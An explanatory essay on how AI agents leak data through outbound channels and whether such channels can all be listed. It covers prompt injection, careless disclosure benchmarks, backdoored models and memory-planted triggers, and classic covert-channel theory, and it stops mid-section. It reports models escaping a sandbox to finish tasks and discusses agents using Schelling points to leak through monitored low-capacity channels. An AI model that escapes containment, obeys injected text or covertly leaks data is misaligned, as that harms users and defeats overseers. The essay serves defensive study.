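# Outbound Channels of AI Agents: Whether Every Path for Leaking Information Can Be Listed

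## What counts as an outbound channel, and how agents come to leak

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, reading the results and deciding what to do next. Its tools give it access to mailboxes, websites and shared folders, so it can also leak information. The paths by which information leaks are called outbound channels, or egress channels. Email is an obvious one, but side effects can also be channels, such as an entry in a web server's log or the time a file changed. Closing these paths requires knowing what they are, and computer security researchers have asked since the 1970s whether they can all be listed.

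### The parts of an agent

An office assistant might read its user's mail, search the web and edit files that the user shares with colleagues. Asked to update the team's travel budget, the model requests a mail search, reads a hotel's confirmation, requests a web search for the current train fare, and then requests a change to the shared spreadsheet. Each function it can call this way is a tool. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes this cycle as a self-directed loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts until it finishes or needs an answer from a person.

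The model itself only produces text, including its requests for tools. Software called the harness reads each request, runs the function and returns the result. According to Matsuoka's *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the harness also prepares the model's context (the text the model works from), keeps memory between sessions, supplies credentials and applies approval rules. *Trustworthy agents in practice* reserves the word for the instructions and guardrails around the model, while Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) uses it for the whole scaffolding, including tools. The wider sense suits the study of leaks better, because what an agent can reach depends on all of that scaffolding. Matsuoka points out that a model on a machine cut off from any network cannot send data anywhere, regardless of how it was trained. A plain chatbot can ordinarily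 disclose information only in its answers, but the same model with mail and web tools can choose an outside destination and have the harness send information there.

### What a receiver can observe

A tool can send information out even when its name, such as "fetch", suggests that it only brings information in. To fetch a page, the harness has to give the website's server the page's address, and servers commonly log the addresses that visitors request. As OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) puts it, "A URL can carry more than a destination". If part of the address came from the user's mail, whoever runs the site can read it in the log. The user may not notice, because software also loads addresses in the background to show an image or preview a link.

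Anthropic's developer documentation page *Web fetch tool* gives the same warning about a tool meant only for reading. Publishers may keep whatever the requested address contains, and the page advises developers to use the tool only in trusted environments or with non-sensitive data. The tool refuses addresses that the model composed itself, but the page says some risk remains.

An outbound channel is therefore any effect of an agent's activity that someone outside the trust boundary can observe and learn from. The trust boundary is the line around the people and systems that are allowed to see the information. A receiver is anyone outside it who observes the effect, whether or not the agent addressed them. In the travel example, the search company is a receiver because it sees the query, and so is anyone outside the team who can open the spreadsheet.

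Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage*, make this idea measurable. They model an agent as a pipeline that selects private items from a source, assembles them into the model's context, computes, and emits output that an observer can see. For each extraction attempt they compare two sets. *U*, or internal exposure, holds the private items that the system selected for its own use, and *V*, or external leakage, holds the items that the observer can recover from the output. If an assistant reads a salary letter but reveals nothing about it, the letter is in *U* and nothing is in *V*. Huang and colleagues count as output both the final answer and tool-call arguments, the values that the model fills in when it calls a tool. Their observer is a person typing questions into the system, so their experiments do not cover a website operator or an eavesdropper, though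 the distinction between *U* and *V* applies to those receivers too. *Silent Egress* (2026) similarly uses network traffic as its evidence of a leak, because a test that reads only the agent's answers misses whatever left through a tool call.

If channels are defined by observation, every useful agent has at least one. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) acknowledges that an agent can always pass on one bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question, by sending something or not sending it. For example, a client who gets a status report every Friday learns something when none arrives. The paper therefore aims only to reduce each channel's capacity (the highest rate at which it can carry information without error) until stealing a password or a customer record through it would take too long to be worthwhile.

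The known paths fall fairly well into four families by receiver. In 1973, the computer scientist Butler Lampson instead classified channels by what they were for.

| Family | Examples | Receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Addressed messages | Emails, chat messages, calendar invitations | The people or accounts that the agent addresses |
| Shared objects | Documents, folders, code repositories | Anyone who can open the object, now or later |
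| Requests | Page fetches, image loads, search queries, name lookups (which turn a site's name into a network address) | Whoever runs the server that answers, and anyone who can read its logs |
| Metadata | Timing, size and order of network traffic | Anyone placed to watch the traffic or to time the responses |

These kinds of channel overlap. A calendar invitation, for example, is both a message to the guests and an entry that other people with access to the calendar may read. Metadata is the least like sending in the everyday sense, because the receiver need not see any content. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviews attacks on chatbots in which an observer infers something about a private conversation solely from the delay before a reply, or from the size and timing of encrypted packets.

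### Three causes of a leak

Much of the writing on leaks concerns prompt injection, where the agent reads material containing text that the model follows as if it were an instruction from the user. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, recalls coining the term and naming it after SQL injection, an older attack on databases that also mixes commands into data. The attack works because the user's request, the mail and the web page all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments it processes, and the model cannot reliably tell which of them have the user's authority. Anyone who can send mail to the office assistant can therefore try to give it instructions.

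According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective attacks now resemble social engineering, using a plausible business message instead of the blunt command earlier attackers wrote. A filter for malicious text must therefore detect a lie, often without the context it would need. Models have still become much harder to fool. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that on one benchmark attackers succeeded against the model Claude Opus 4.7 in roughly 0.1% of single attempts, and in 5–6% of cases when they could adapt over a hundred attempts. In August 2026 Anthropic published a commissioned test of newer models, running in a mode of its coding agent that screens risky actions, and none of 720 attempts succeeded. Willison would love to believe the result but wants more independent confirmation, and he doubts that the screening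 could catch a harmful software package that the agent installs in good faith. The test also covered only one vendor's coding product, so it provides little evidence about an assistant assembled from assorted tools.

Even if prompt injection were fully prevented, agents could still leak information by mistake. Du and colleagues give the example of an assistant that writes to a man's manager and reveals that he is talking to other employers. In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) measured such mistakes with no attacker present. They filled a simulated workspace of six applications with one person's messages, appointments and lists, then gave 15 agents 117 everyday tasks, such as sending a colleague the list of office supplies. For each task, they decided in advance which items the output had to include and which it had to leave out. On average, the agents disclosed a forbidden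 item in 67.9% of scenarios, and 12 of the 15 did so in more than half. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 13.7% of scenarios and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 98.3%, although Gemini more often included every required item (96.6% against 81.2%).

Those rates surely overstate the danger in ordinary use, because the program that generated the scenarios favoured ones in which other models had already leaked. Goel and Gurevych treat the figures as a ranking of agents, not a forecast. The ranking still shows that agents that are better at the task are not necessarily less likely to leak. Leaks also happen outside simulations. In *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, Markovic (2026) reports that the screenshots came from more than 300 organisations.

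The remaining cause is the model itself, which someone may have tampered with or which may pursue its own goals. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) studies a downloadable model that an attacker has retrained to pass on users' data through ordinary-looking retrieval requests. Matsuoka adds that an attacker can plant a similar dormant rule in an agent's stored memory or in an extension to its harness, without changing the model. The log of tool calls may look the same in all these cases and after a prompt injection, but each needs a different fix.

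Cases in which a model leaks information for its own ends are harder to document. Anthropic describes milder related cases, including Claude models that "helpfully" escaped a sandbox, a closed-off environment for running programs, to complete a task. It is debatable whether that was a mistake or something worse. Anthropic observes more broadly that more capable models make fewer errors but are better at finding routes around restrictions, including routes nobody had thought to forbid.

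### Why the cause matters

The cause of a leak largely determines who receives the data, and so which channels to check. An agent that leaks by mistake isn't trying to hide anything, so it writes the wrong thing in plain words to someone the user named, or leaves a file where strangers can open it. The channels to check in that case are addressed messages and shared objects. An outsider who injects instructions into an agent needs the data to arrive somewhere they can read it. Requests then matter too, because anyone can run a web server and read its log.

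With a tampered model, the sender and the receiver may have agreed beforehand on what an innocent-looking signal means, so metadata becomes a concern even if it can carry very little information. This ordering is based more on plausibility than on measurement, and an injected instruction could in principle use the subtler channels too.

Matsuoka writes the conditions for a deliberate leak as a conjunction, S ∧ T ∧ A ∧ E ∧ R. The agent must have access to a secret (S), something must trigger the behaviour (T), the agent must have the authority to act (A), an exit path must be open (E), and an adversary must be able to receive or decode the result (R). If any one is missing, the leak fails. An accidental leak needs no hidden trigger, and its receiver can be anyone who reads what arrives, but it still requires the secret, the authority and the exit path.

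### The lethal trifecta

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a rule of thumb for prompt injection. An agent is vulnerable to data theft when it has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate externally. The office assistant meets all three conditions from the start, because the mailbox is private, strangers can write to it, and the assistant can send mail and make web requests.

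An assistant needs private data to be of much use, and it cannot read mail or browse without exposure to untrusted content. Willison therefore regards external communication as by far the easiest of these abilities to restrict. In June 2026 he welcomed ChatGPT's new Lockdown Mode, which restricts it by limiting outbound network requests. Injected text can still reach the model and distort its answers. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's security chief, said the mode was "not meant for everyone" because it removes some functionality.

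But restricting external communication requires knowing what it includes. An administrator can point to the mailbox or folder that holds the private data, and can treat everything from outside as untrusted. External communication is harder to define. Willison calls the ways in which a tool might communicate outward "almost limitless" and mentions, among others, loading an image and offering the user a link to click. An inventory of outbound channels tries to define this part of the trifecta by listing them. It is more useful than the trifecta alone suggests, because an agent can also leak private data by honest mistake, which requires a way out but no untrusted content.

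### Allowlists and scanners

An allowlist blocks every destination except those an administrator has approved. The administrator does not have to list every forbidden destination, but data can still leak. OpenAI says a list of trusted sites is not enough because a trusted site may redirect the visitor to another one, and a strict list produces so many warnings that people learn to click through them. After data left one of its products through an approved domain, Anthropic now suggests thinking of each entry as a "capability grant", since permission to contact a site is permission to use every function the site offers, including uploads.

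The other common control is to scan outgoing content for secrets. Software compares the content with known patterns of passwords, access keys or personal data, and holds back anything that matches. OpenAI uses a related check in ChatGPT. The check looks for information from the conversation that is about to be sent to a third party, then either asks the user to confirm or blocks the transmission.

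A scanner can find only what it can recognise. Heaton (2026), in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself*, notes that tools which catch passwords in code do not look inside pictures. A deliberate sender is harder still to catch, because someone who knows about the scanner can change the form of the data. If the information is in the timing of a harmless message to a permitted address, the allowlist will let the message through and the scanner will find nothing in it.

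## Theory: whether every channel can be listed

In the early 1970s, many people's programs often ran on one shared computer, and a customer might want to run data through somebody else's program. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how the customer could keep that program from passing the data on. Lampson listed channels and proposed some rules for blocking them, but doubted that anyone could show such a list to be complete. Researchers have since found a way to prove, without listing channels, that a system has none of certain kinds, but the proof covers only the effects included in its mathematical model.

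### Lampson's confinement problem

In Lampson's example, a customer gives confidential data to a service, and the service's owner must not learn that data. Ordinary access controls can keep the service away from the customer's other files, but not from the data it needs for its work. If the service does its job badly, the customer can use the wrong answers to claim compensation, but a leak generally leaves no sign. Confinement means running the service so that it can pass information only to its caller. Lampson wanted this to hold for any program, including one written to leak, and accepted that some programs would not work when confined. An AI office assistant with access to its user's mail is in the same position as the service.

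Lampson's list has seven possible leaks. A service can hold the data until its owner calls it, if it has memory that lasts between calls. It can write the data to a permanent file in the owner's directory, or to a temporary file that the owner reads before the job ends. It can send a message to one of the owner's programs. It can also hide information in its bill, because the owner must get a copy. Restricting the format of bills still leaves room for a few bits or tens of bits.

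Lampson credits two subtler leaks to A. G. Fraser of Bell Laboratories. The first works on systems that stop one program from writing to a file while another is reading it. When the service opens a file for reading, the owner's program can tell, because it can no longer write to that file. In the second, the service varies how much it computes and how much it uses the disk, which affects the speed of the machine for everyone else. This signal is noisy, but by information theory a suitable code will get a message through however small the effect is, as long as it is not zero.

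Lampson groups these leaks into storage, legitimate and covert channels. A storage channel is anything the operating system keeps that the service can change and another program can read, including files and file locks. A legitimate channel is a declared output, such as the bill. Lampson used "covert channel" only for effects that nobody intended for transferring information at all, such as the load on the machine. Later writers use the term for any unintended path used to pass information against policy, so it now covers file locks too.

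Lampson's simplest rule, total isolation, forbids a confined program from keeping memory between calls or calling any other program. That would prevent leaks, but it is impractical because even reading a file involves a call to the operating system. The looser transitivity rule lets a confined program call another program if the customer trusts that program not to leak, or if the system confines it too. The customer has to trust the supervisor, Lampson's term for the core of the operating system, because nobody can confine it.

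Lampson adds a rule called masking for the bill and the load on the machine, under which the customer determines everything that the service puts into the channel. The customer can set the bill just as a buyer states the price on a purchase order, and the service may refuse the job just as a seller may refuse the order. The remaining rule, enforcement, requires the supervisor to make the service's effect on the machine match what the customer specified, for instance by slowing the service down or generating unnecessary disk activity.

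These rules work only if the supervisor's designers know all the channels. Lampson says the designers must list every channel and block each one, and he describes the number as "surprisingly large, but certainly not infinite". But he sees little prospect of "any rigorous way of identifying every channel" in a system of even moderate complexity, so a list could be complete without anyone being able to prove it. Because enforcement may take considerable resources, Lampson also suggests a less demanding alternative for customers who can accept some leakage: limiting the capacity of the covert channels instead of closing them.

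### The cost of closing timing channels

Steven Lipner replied to Lampson in 1975. According to the lecture notes *Nondeducibility, Confinement & Covert Channels*, Lipner concluded that designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency. To close storage channels, they could use the *-property, a rule for classified files, which stops a program that has read secret data from writing where less-cleared users can read. Applying the rule meant identifying every object that could hold data, which Lipner thought difficult but possible.

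Timing channels were harder to close. Lipner considered giving each program a virtual clock that depends only on its own activity, so that it could not notice delays that other programs cause. But the people at the terminals would still have their own sense of time. Closing these channels seemed to him to carry an unreasonable performance penalty, and he thought it might be impossible wherever programs share physical resources.

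According to Multicians, a site about the Multics time-sharing system, hiding how much processor time the more secret programs were using would have wasted some of that time. The scheduler would have had to reserve time slots for those programs and leave the processor idle when they did not need it. The site says another Multics timing channel, which used virtual memory, was about as fast as email for short messages.

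Even storage channels were less settled than Lipner's conclusion suggests. He had also named the "high water mark" rule as sufficient to close them. This rule gives each new object the classification of the most secret object that its creator has read. Saltzer (1975), in *A Note on Lipner's Comment on the Confinement Problem*, pointed out that the rule opens a new channel if less-cleared users can see that such objects exist, because their number can carry a message. Saltzer thought that the *-property avoids this problem, because it appears to forbid creating objects that those users can detect.

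### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined noninterference by what the receiver sees. Suppose Ann edits salaries and Bob reads a noticeboard on the same computer. Ann does not interfere with Bob if, for every possible sequence of commands from the two of them, Bob sees exactly what he would have seen had Ann done nothing.

In the formal version, *w* is a sequence of commands, each labelled with the user who issued it. Write out(*w*, *u*) for what user *u* sees after the system has processed *w*, and purge(*w*, *G*) for the same sequence with every command from the group *G* deleted. Then *G* does not interfere with another group *H* if

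out(*w*, *u*) = out(purge(*w*, *G*), *u*) for every sequence *w* and every user *u* in *H*.

This definition covers anything that changes what *u* sees, whether or not the designers thought of it as a channel, so it doesn't need to mention files, locks or bills. The standard is strict. In one of Goguen and Meseguer's examples, the commands that create and edit a file must not interfere with a certain user. If the file did not exist at the start, it must still appear not to exist to that user, whatever anyone else has done. Goguen and Meseguer contrast their method with flow analysis, which collects every flow that might be possible and then has to deal with many that can never occur.

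The definition rules out every leak only if the function *out* includes everything the receiver can observe. Goguen and Meseguer assume that *out* holds all the information the system gives its users. They add that users can presumably learn things in other ways, but they do not try to describe these. If *out* records the text of an answer but not the delay before it, a system can satisfy the definition and still leak through timing. Somebody therefore still has to list what a receiver can observe, though that list is probably shorter than a list of all the ways to influence those observations.

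Noninterference can also be too strict. The lecture notes *Nondeducibility, Confinement & Covert Channels* describe a system that scrambles one user's secret message with another user's random string and shows the result to a public user. If the string is truly random, the public user learns nothing about the message. But deleting the message would change what the public user sees, so the system fails the noninterference test.

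The property would also make an office assistant useless if applied without exceptions, because an assistant whose mailbox could never affect the outside world could not reply to an email. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, studies policies that let information through only via a particular intermediary. In the main example, the body of a message can reach a network only through an encryption device, while the header goes through a separate bypass. Rushby notes that specifying what the device and the bypass must do is a separate problem. For the office assistant, a proof of this kind could establish that private data leaves only by email, but not that the emails are harmless.

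### The unwinding theorem

Nobody can test the definition one sequence at a time, because there are infinitely many sequences. The unwinding theorem, which Goguen and Meseguer introduced in a later paper, reduces the job to checking single steps. In Rushby's version, whoever writes the proof first decides which internal states of the system look alike to each observer. The proof then has to establish three conditions:

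- **Output consistency:** if two states look alike to an observer, that observer's commands produce the same outputs in both.
- **Step consistency:** if two states look alike and the same command runs in both, the resulting states also look alike.
- **Local respect for the policy:** a command from someone who must not interfere with the observer leaves the state looking the same to that observer.

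To see why these conditions are enough, imagine two copies of the system that start in the same state. One copy runs every command, and the other skips Ann's. When Ann issues a command, only the first copy runs it, and local respect means that this copy still looks the same to Bob. When Bob issues a command, both copies run it, and step consistency keeps them looking alike to him. The copies therefore look alike to Bob after any sequence of commands, so by output consistency he gets the same answers from both.

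A proof of this kind can find a channel that nobody suspected. Suppose that Ann's edits also update a "last changed" time that Bob can read. Bob's view is then different after an edit, local respect fails for that command, and the proof cannot go through until somebody changes the system or the policy. The designers do have to check every command, but they know what the commands are because they wrote them. (The shared resource matrix, a method from the same period, looks for such effects in a table of resources and operations.)

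Proofs can have mistakes too. Goguen and Meseguer later recognised that their first treatment of policies with intermediaries was incorrect. Rushby, who used a computer to check his own proof, argues that a subsequent theorem by Haigh and Young was also wrong.

### Why no tool can check every program

No tool can determine for every program whether it leaks. Volpano and Smith's *A Type-Based Approach to Program Security* calls the question "of course, undecidable". An automatic check therefore can't always replace an unwinding proof, even though the proof takes skill and time.

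The usual argument against a perfect leak detector relies on the halting problem, which is that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually finish. If we take any program that handles no secrets and add a final instruction that publishes a password, the new program leaks if the original part finishes and otherwise never reaches the added instruction. A perfect leak detector would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

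A tool can still be useful if it sometimes rejects programs that do not leak. Volpano and Smith's checker gives each variable a security level and rejects any program in which a variable might affect another at a lower level. It also catches indirect copying, such as a loop that adds one to a public number each time it subtracts one from a secret number. But it would reject a program that copies a secret salary into a public field and then overwrites the field with zero, even though the final output reveals nothing. Any checker that always gives an answer and never passes a leaking program must reject some harmless ones.

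The impossibility depends on unlimited memory. According to *On the Decidability of Model-Checking Information Flow Properties*, a tool can decide a range of information-flow properties for systems with finitely many states, but not for pushdown systems, which add an unlimited stack. A real computer has finite memory, so a tool could in principle examine all its states, but there are far too many to examine in practice. Undecidability also does not rule out a proof about one particular program.

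### What the seL4 proof covers

The strongest such proof is for seL4, a microkernel, or small operating-system core, that can divide a computer into partitions and control how they communicate. *seL4*, a 2013 paper by Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, presents a computer-checked proof that the kernel enforces a variant of noninterference between partitions. The proof covers the 8,830 lines of C code that implement the kernel, not just a simplified design.

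Murray and colleagues assume that all the software in the partitions is malicious and works together, and that the attacker knows the code of the whole system and can try any instruction or kernel call. If administrators configure the system as the proof requires, this software still cannot use the kernel's storage to pass information in violation of the policy.

The team used an unwinding condition to prove the property for an abstract specification of the kernel. They then relied on an earlier proof that the C code does only what the specification allows. The information-flow work took about 51 person-months, and the earlier proof had taken about 25 person-years.

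Murray and colleagues also found channels, some of which at first surprised people who had worked with seL4 for years. For example, the kernel deletes an object when the last reference to it disappears. A partition that gave up its reference could therefore learn something about whether another partition still held one. The researchers closed this channel by requiring a spare copy of each such reference, stored where no partition can delete it. The kernel also did not isolate partitions' device interrupts from one another, so the proof requires administrators to disable all interrupts except the timer's.

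The proof doesn't cover timing channels. For example, partitions can affect one another through shared processor caches, and a partition can overrun its time slot. Murray and colleagues argue that nobody can fully rule out such channels on modern commodity hardware, and that designers can at best reduce their capacity. Forty years after Lampson's note, the easier alternative he proposed, limiting a channel's capacity, was still the recommended treatment for timing channels.

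The proof also assumes that the hardware, the compiler, about 450 lines of assembly code and the start-up code are correct, and that devices cannot access memory directly. Murray and Sewell (2013) report that a further proof about the compiled code removes the need to trust the compiler. The assumption about hardware is harder to remove. If engineers moved seL4 to a processor with extra registers and forgot to clear them when switching between partitions, those registers would be a storage channel. The proof might still hold, because its model of the machine does not include those registers.

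The seL4 result therefore rules out every forbidden storage channel within its model, including those nobody has imagined. An agent's harness could run on such a kernel, which would keep the agent from reaching partitions it isn't permitted to contact. But the mail servers and websites an agent uses are outside the model, and the agent is permitted to contact them. For this reason, some newer designs apply flow rules to the agent's tool calls.

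### When one bit is enough

*A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) argues that, for channels nobody can close, limiting the number of leaked bits need not limit the harm. In the paper's version of Lampson's example, the customer can tell only whether a bill looks roughly right, and she knows only that the total leak cannot exceed the hidden capacity of each bill multiplied by the number of bills. A strategic service, meaning one that can reason about the effects of what it sends, can use that capacity to leak the most damaging fact in her data.

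A yes or no is useless unless the receiver knows which question it answers. Schroeder de Witt argues that two capable agents may not have to use the channel to agree on the question, in which case the channel needs to carry only the answer. The agents share knowledge of the world, and some facts stand out so clearly that each agent can expect the other to pick them. Game theorists call such a choice a Schelling point.

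According to Schroeder de Witt, a capacity bound still supports a conclusion about harm if at least one of three conditions holds:

- The sender is not strategic.
- The sender and receiver lack the shared knowledge they would need to settle on the same harmful fact.
- The remaining capacity is lower than the entropy of the most harmful fact available to them. (Entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain the receiver is before any message arrives.)

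An assistant that can read a patient's medical record and leak one bit a day would need about 22,000 years to leak a one-megabyte record, which contains eight million bits. If it first compressed the record to a tenth of its size, it would still need more than 2,000 years. This limit protects the patient well if the harm is spread evenly through the record. But it takes only one bit to reveal whether the patient has a particular disease, so the assistant could leak that on the first day.

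A 128-bit encryption key is an intermediate case. It would take about four months to leak, so replacing it every month would defeat the attempt, but a patient's diagnosis can't be protected this way because it can't be replaced.

The entropy condition is also weaker than it looks. If the patient has a 50% chance of having the disease, the entropy of the diagnosis is one bit. Suppose the assistant can send a single yes or no, and noise reverses it 11% of the time. The capacity of that channel is half a bit, less than the entropy, so the condition holds, but a receiver who believes the message will be right 89% of the time. Elsewhere in the note, Schroeder de Witt sets a stricter standard for bounding the harm, which is that the channel must carry almost no information about the fact. That amounts to removing the channel.

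Moskowitz and Kang made part of this argument in *Covert Channels* (1994), warning that a channel's capacity describes its long-run rate and can mislead when the message is short. They imagine a noiseless channel that takes one tick to send the first bit, two ticks for the second, four for the third and so on. Sending *n* bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the average rate is *n*/(2ⁿ − 1) bits per tick. This approaches zero as *n* grows, so the channel's capacity is zero. Yet it delivers four bits in 15 ticks. Moskowitz and Kang proposed a "small message criterion" that also takes into account the length of the message and how accurately it arrives.

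Schroeder de Witt acknowledges that researchers already measure leaks by their value to an adversary. He says the new element is a sender that chooses for itself what to leak, using shared knowledge that the overseer lacks.

His contrast with conventional software seems overstated, though. He writes that an ordinary program has no reason to prefer a credit score to an arbitrary fragment of the record, but a malicious programmer does have one and can build that preference into the program. Prompt injection can do the same to an agent. An attacker who asks for one particular diagnosis has already chosen what to leak, so the agent needs neither goals of its own nor insight into what would do the most harm.

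Schelling points therefore matter mainly for agents that leak without outside instructions, and there is less evidence about such agents. Schroeder de Witt cites studies in which language models tended to settle on the same conventions in coordination games, but he reports no experiment of his own and describes some of the relevant work as preliminary.

He also expects the problem to grow as agents improve. A more capable monitor mainly gets better at finding channels and reducing their capacity, while a more capable agent gets better at using whatever capacity is left. This is plausible, but nobody has yet measured which effect is larger. He recommends designing systems to limit the harm even if some information leaks. For a one-bit secret such as a diagnosis, the surest way is to keep it out of the agent's context whenever the task does not need it.

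## Operating-system evaluations that tried to list every channel

Lampson doubted that anyone could prove a list of channels complete, but in the 1980s the US Department of Defense began to demand such lists from companies that wanted its higher security ratings for their operating systems. The companies and their evaluators developed several search methods that did not depend on guesswork. Records from a few real systems give some idea of how many channels each method missed, how many false alarms it raised and how much work it took.

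### What the Orange Book required

The US Department of Defense published its criteria for judging secure computers in August 1983 and made them a departmental standard in December 1985. The document is usually called the Orange Book, after its cover. It ranks systems in four divisions, from D at the bottom to A at the top, and splits some divisions into numbered classes. Developers of systems in class B2 or above had to analyse covert channels. The department's *Requirement Directory*, which arranges the rules by subject, lists what developers had to do at each class.

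| Class | What the developer had to search for | Method |
|---|---|---|
| B2 | Covert storage channels | A "thorough search" |
| B3 | All covert channels, including timing channels | A "thorough search" |
| A1 | All covert channels, including timing channels | A "thorough search" that uses formal methods |

At all three classes, the developer also had to measure or estimate each channel's maximum bandwidth, which in these documents means the same as capacity. The system had to be able to record events that might form part of a known storage channel, and the developer had to document the bandwidth of any storage channel that these records would not reveal. A system could therefore pass with covert channels in it, as long as the developer had found them and measured or estimated the bandwidth of each.

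The rules did not explain what made a search thorough. Explaining this was one purpose of *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993), published by the National Computer Security Center, which evaluated commercial systems against the Orange Book. The center did not prescribe a method, but it ruled out undocumented ones that evaluators could not repeat on their own test cases. Repeatability is a weaker standard than completeness, because two searches can miss the same channel, but it was one that evaluators could check.

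### A variable and two operations

Virgil Gligor, the guide's main author, describes a channel as a combination of a variable inside the trusted computing base, an operation that alters the variable, and an operation that views it. The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that enforces the security policy. A complete search would find every such combination that lets information pass in violation of the policy. There can be many, since about ten to forty operations can alter or view a typical channel variable in UNIX.

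In one of Gligor's examples, a secret directory sits inside a less secret one. UNIX refuses to remove a directory that still has files in it, so a user without clearance who tries to remove the secret directory can tell from the refusal that it is not empty. The variable is whether the directory is empty. Creating or deleting a file alters this variable, and trying to remove the directory views it. Multics did not have this channel because it let users remove a directory together with its contents. UNIX designers could not easily do the same because existing programs relied on the refusal.

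A channel of this kind needs no access to the files themselves. Jonathan Millen also observed in *Covert Channel Capacity* (1987) that the error message denying access to an object is itself a source of information. His paper gave covert channels a basis in information theory.

Whether a path counts as a covert channel also depends on the policy. Under Gligor's preferred definition, communication between two programs is covert only if the policy forbids it. If a policy lets unclassified programs send data to secret ones, a file lock that carries information in that direction is not a covert channel, but it would be one under a policy that kept the two programs entirely apart. Changing the policy can therefore change the list of covert channels even if the machine stays the same.

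### Kemmerer's shared resource matrix

In 1983 Richard Kemmerer proposed a way to find these combinations with a table, the shared resource matrix. Gligor sets it out as follows:

1. List every operation that programs can ask the trusted computing base to perform, using its manuals, its specification or its source code.
2. Give each operation a row and each attribute of a shared resource a column. Mark an entry R if the operation reads the attribute and M if it modifies it.
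3. Add the indirect reads. If an operation reads *x*, and some operation sets *x* according to the value of *y*, then the first operation indirectly reads *y* and gets an R in that column too. Continue until there is nothing left to add, which mathematicians call taking the transitive closure.
4. Examine each column that contains both an R and an M, and label the candidate. L means that a legal channel already connects the two programs, N that the receiver would learn nothing useful, and S that the sender and the receiver are the same program. P marks a potential covert channel.
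5. For each P, look for a realistic way to use it.

Here is a much simplified matrix for two operations in Secure Xenix, an IBM version of UNIX that Gligor and colleagues analysed:

| Operation | File length | Number of free disk blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Shrink a file | R, M | R, M |
| Report free space | R (indirect) | R |

Shrinking a file frees disk blocks, and how many it frees depends on how long the file was. The report reads only the number of free blocks, but that number depends partly on file lengths, so the third step adds an indirect R to the report's row. If a secret program can shrink a file and an unclassified program can ask for the report, both columns get a P.

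The last step removes candidate channels that a program cannot use. In UNIX, for example, the operations for reading and writing files share an internal function, but some flows inside it occur only during a write. An analyst who looked at the function alone would list those flows for reads too.

The matrix works on plain English descriptions as well as formal ones, and it can include hardware. In principle it also covers timing channels, although Gligor says it gives no particular help in finding them. Its main weakness is that analysts cannot use it to show that a single operation is secure on its own. A new operation may read something that older ones modify, so analysts must recheck the whole table whenever the system gains a function. *The Confinement Problem* (Crowell, Ng and colleagues, 2013) says the method offers better assurance than the ad hoc searches before it, but no guarantee.

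### Flow analysis and its false alarms

Syntactic flow analysis, the main automated alternative, examines a specification or program one statement at a time. Like Volpano and Smith's checker, it follows indirect flows as well as direct copying. For each flow, it generates a formula requiring the destination's security level to be at least as high as the source's. A theorem prover tries to prove the formulas, and any formula it cannot prove indicates a possible channel.

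This method has advantages over the matrix. A computer can do much of the work, the method can be applied to one operation at a time, and it finds every flow that leads to a covert channel in the text it is given. But it also reports flows that could never break the policy. The tool needs a security level for every variable, but Gligor explains that many of the internal variables behind covert channels have no fixed level, because their sensitivity changes with the programs using them.

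In one case from Secure Xenix, the analysis reports an illegal flow through the settings of a message queue. The flow is harmless because the code checks the caller's permissions before letting the caller change or see those settings. The tool reports it anyway because it follows the path of the data without accounting for the effect of those checks.

Gligor reports that when analysts applied a flow tool to SCOMP, a secure system from Honeywell, 68 formulas could not be proved. Only 14 of them corresponded to covert channels, so about four in five were false alarms. Gligor also reports that another tool flagged 117 illegal flows in a twenty-line program, and all but one were false. That second result comes from the minutes of a 1990 workshop and concerns a tiny program, so it is weak evidence of the usual error rate. The SCOMP result is stronger evidence because it comes from a whole system,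 though it covers only one system and one tool. Millen had noticed the same tendency to overestimate flows.

Flow analysis is therefore better for a formal specification, because a tool can check each new piece as the designers write it. The matrix is more practical when the analyst has only an informal description, which no tool can parse. With either method, a person has to determine which potential channels are real. Gligor did not consider that step especially laborious, since there are typically several orders of magnitude fewer potential channels than flows.

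### What the searches missed

Missing an operation is worse than raising a false alarm, which only wastes an analyst's time, because it leaves the list incomplete. Gligor tested how much the results depend on the analyst's source material. He filled in the matrix for three internal variables of the Xenix file system twice, once from the reference manuals and once from an automated analysis of the Secure Xenix source code. The matrix based on the manuals omitted about half of the relevant operations for the variable that holds a file's mode, and a third of those for the table of open files.

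Even for operations that the manuals did connect with these variables, the source code supplied more than half of the marks. The comparison is small, and another manual might do better. It probably also understates the problem, since it used the automated analysis as the standard, and that analysis may have had gaps.

Formal specifications have gaps too. The SCOMP team compared its specification with the finished code and found that a significant amount of the code, including code for performance monitoring, debugging and auditing, had no counterpart in the specification. The developers had considered this code irrelevant to the security policy, but its variables could serve as storage channels. Gligor calls any guarantee that a search of specifications has found all the storage channels in the code "questionable at best".

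Source code is the most complete material to search for channels, and Gligor recommends searching it even at class B2, where the rules did not require it. One analysis of Secure Xenix avoided most false alarms by considering what the code meant. It took two programmer-years of skilled manual work and still could not find channels that arise in the hardware. Proving noninterference would have been more conclusive, but in 1993 Gligor thought it might be impractical for a trusted computing base of significant size, and nobody had suitable tools.

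### Measuring how fast a channel leaks

After finding a channel, a developer next had to work out its bandwidth. One example in the National Computer Security Center's guide is the inode table. UNIX keeps a file's details in a record called an inode, and it holds the inodes of open files in a table of limited size. When the table is full, an attempt to open another file fails, so a program can learn from the failure that another program has filled the table.

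The simple formula for bandwidth is

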